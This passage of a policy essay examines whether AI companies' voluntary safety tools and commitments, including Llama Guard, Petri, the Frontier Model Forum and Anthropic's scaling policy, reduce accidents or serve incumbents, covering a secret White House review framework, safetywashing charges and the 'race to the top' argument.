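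The last check is the most informative, because a company that is only pretending is less likely to support a costly rule. The next table applies all five checks to Meta's classifier, Anthropic's auditing tool and the industry body that both companies belong to.

| What to check | Llama Guard | Petri | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with own use | Meta says it prioritises such safeguards in its own products, which doesn't establish that it uses Llama Guard | Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 | Members exchange findings about their own models |
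| Maintenance | New versions up to at least April 2025 | A second version, then a handover to Meridian Labs | Regular reports up to at least July 2026 |
| Licence | Permissive at launch; one later version excludes EU companies | Open source | Reports are public, warnings go only to members |
| Measuring uptake | The launch announcement counts Llama downloads and sets no target for the filter | No known count; xAI disclosed its own use | No published count of warnings |
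| Binding rules | Meta has not signed the EU code for general-purpose models | Anthropic backed California's SB 53, but critics say it tried to weaken other bills | The forum doesn't lobby |

Llama Guard looks most like product promotion. The version that excludes European companies came under the same licence as Meta's multimodal Llama models. Meta may have had legal reasons for the exclusion, but a company that mainly wanted fewer accidents would have tried to release the filter on separate terms, since a Mistral chatbot can cause harm as easily as a Llama one. Meta has also maintained the filter for years, which suggests it wanted more than a day of good publicity.

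Petri fits the accident explanation better. Anthropic itself relies on the tool and has given up control of it. Anthropic also gains from Petri's credibility as a common standard and from published results that have made Claude look good.

Anthropic's record on binding rules is disputed. SB 53 exempts small challengers from its expensive duties, so Anthropic's support for the law did little to burden them. But the law may also have required little change from Anthropic, which wrote in its endorsement that the requirements "would formalize practices" it and many other frontier companies already followed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken New York's RAISE Act, European rules and an earlier California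 bill, SB 1047. The critic also disputes co-founder Jack Clark's claim that the RAISE Act would harm small companies.

A draft federal bill written by Anthropic and leaked in October 2026 adds to the doubts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, finds it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He judges it not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reports a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company eventually wants. A company that mainly wanted to avoid accidents could sincerely prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones, so the strictness of that rule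 matters most.

The forum's results are mixed. Its reports and confidential warnings can help prevent accidents, but its work against distillation also protects its members' market position. The forum doesn't lobby, so the last check has to be applied to its members, who differ on the EU code.

### Rules that only the large companies have read

A voluntary standard can unintentionally favour incumbents, because the companies that help write it can prepare before others know what it requires.

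A 2026 dispute in the United States shows how this might happen. An executive order of June 2 led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews powerful AI models before their release. The administration finished the framework by August 1 and previewed it to a select group of technology companies. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of those conversations.

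Twenty-eight organisations, from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked the president on September 9 to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for national security, but warn that showing the framework only to the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", meaning that an industry comes to control the officials who oversee it. Stan (2026) makes the same point about competition in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

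The advantage is mostly time. Suppose the framework calls for three weeks of government access to a finished model. A company that learned this in August can schedule the review alongside its own final tests. A challenger that finds out only when its model is ready must either delay its release by three weeks or launch without a review that its rivals can advertise.

Requests for the framework's text have failed so far. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for it at the start of September (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In October two Democratic senators asked officials about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). On October 30 the government told Protect Democracy that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document titled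 "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026).

The secrecy may do less damage to competition than the letter suggests. According to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), the plan would exempt lower-cost open models, so many of the companies left out of the preview would have no review to prepare for. The secrecy is a greater disadvantage for a challenger with a closed model, or one whose customers want to know that the government has examined what they are buying.

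Defenders of voluntary standards can reply that free tools offset the fixed costs that would otherwise keep small companies out. A fixed cost of $20 million is 40% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 million. If sharing removes 80% of the cost, the remainder is 8% of revenue. That is still a far larger share than a large company would spend, but the small company might be able to afford it.

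This reply works when everyone can read the standard. A challenger can download VCT and compare its score with the published ones, but it can't use a free tool to find out what an unpublished framework requires. The government could fix this without any loss to the leaders just by publishing seven pages, with redactions if necessary.

Leaders can also gain legal protection from voluntary agreements. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) interprets the White House accord of September 2026 as something like "a soft antitrust waiver", because it approves regular meetings where the signatories set safety standards. Challengers that didn't sign don't have this protection. But it is uncertain even for the signatories. The morning after the signing, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition and consumer protection agency, revealed an investigation into several of them.

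### Safetywashing and the statement against Anthropic

Critics call it safetywashing when a company uses the appearance of safety work to earn trust that its conduct doesn't justify. The word is modelled on greenwashing, the same practice with environmental claims. A company could do this by releasing a free test that its own models pass easily, or a free filter that it would never rely on in its own products.

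The most prominent accusation of this kind came on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's share offering. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, charges that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that improves itself. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including safety researchers, open-source advocates and people who want AI development to go as fast as possible.

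According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the centre makes three charges:

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause development on its own.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". A few signatories have business interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

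The statement doesn't mention shared tools. Its charges concern speed, pauses and lobbying, which free tools hardly affect. The Center for AI Safety itself maintains WMDP and MASK, which challengers use much as they use Petri. Petri could therefore be useful even if Anthropic's overall reputation is better than it deserves. To show that a particular release is safetywashing, a critic would need evidence that the tool doesn't work or that the company overstates what it does.

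The statement's charge about weaker pledges is largely accurate, though its word "quietly" is debatable. Anthropic explained the new policy in a public post, but never said outright there that it had given up a promise to pause. It said it made the change because tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to achieve. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

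*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that admitting such limits is better than keeping commitments that nobody will follow in practice. An outsider deciding how much to trust Anthropic should still count the change against it, because a promise to pause is valuable mainly when it is hard to keep.

### Whether good practice pushes rivals to match it

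Anthropic argues in its defence that competition can improve safety. In what Amodei calls the "race to the top", a leader shows that careful development is possible, and customers, employees and governments then expect the same of its rivals. In the decision rule, these expectations raise the benefit of complying while shared tools lower the cost, so the two should work better together. A company can't easily claim that a safeguard is impractical once a competitor has used it and shared it.

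In an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei listed nine safety decisions that had cost Anthropic commercially. In the clearest example, Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but didn't release them generally until June, when stronger cybersecurity safeguards were ready. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Challengers have seldom publicly taken such expensive steps. Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

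Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion in computing, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the weaker scaling policy. Amodei called the spending ordinary business, defended the policy change as necessary flexibility, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's nine points better.

Some evidence suggests that rivals follow a leader's safety practices. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its scaling policy. It also says that some companies built filters like its own for questions about biological weapons, and that its policy helped inform the laws in California, New York and Europe.

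Imitation only partly explains why companies published safety frameworks, since promises made at the Seoul summit and later legal deadlines also pushed them to do so. OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved earliest, so their frameworks are the best evidence for the race to the top. But both were leaders, with the staff to write them and reputations to protect. There is much weaker evidence that challengers follow a leader's example without other pressure.

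Rivals that watch a leader closely enough to copy its improvements will also notice when it weakens its safety commitments. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own.

Amodei believes the strategy works far better when the company using it is at the frontier. This gives Anthropic a safety reason to do what its investors want anyway. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signatory of the statement, objects to this reasoning in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written as So8res (2026). He argues that a company that sets out to build superintelligence because it can race more safely than others has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make racing seem necessary. Free tools do little to fulfil that duty, since they make the race safer without slowing it.

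A race to the top also needs someone to reward the winner, and there is little evidence that buyers do. Amodei says that rivals sometimes sell against Anthropic by pointing to its strict biological safeguards, which would mean some customers see them as a defect. He has an interest in showing that safety is costly, but OpenAI's Sam Altman has described the contrast in similar terms. Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology" when explaining how OpenAI's approach differs from Anthropic's, according to Austin.

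Public opinion is more favourable. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. That support may influence legislators, but it doesn't show what businesses will pay for. Safety ratings could link public support to purchasing if large customers wrote a minimum grade into their contracts. The Future of Life Institute already compares companies in its safety index, but evidence that a better grade wins sales is hard to find.

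Investors' motives are equally unclear. Anthropic's record share offering went ahead the day after the statement appeared, so the accusation didn't keep buyers away. They may have valued the company's safety record, given the criticism little weight or expected large profits.
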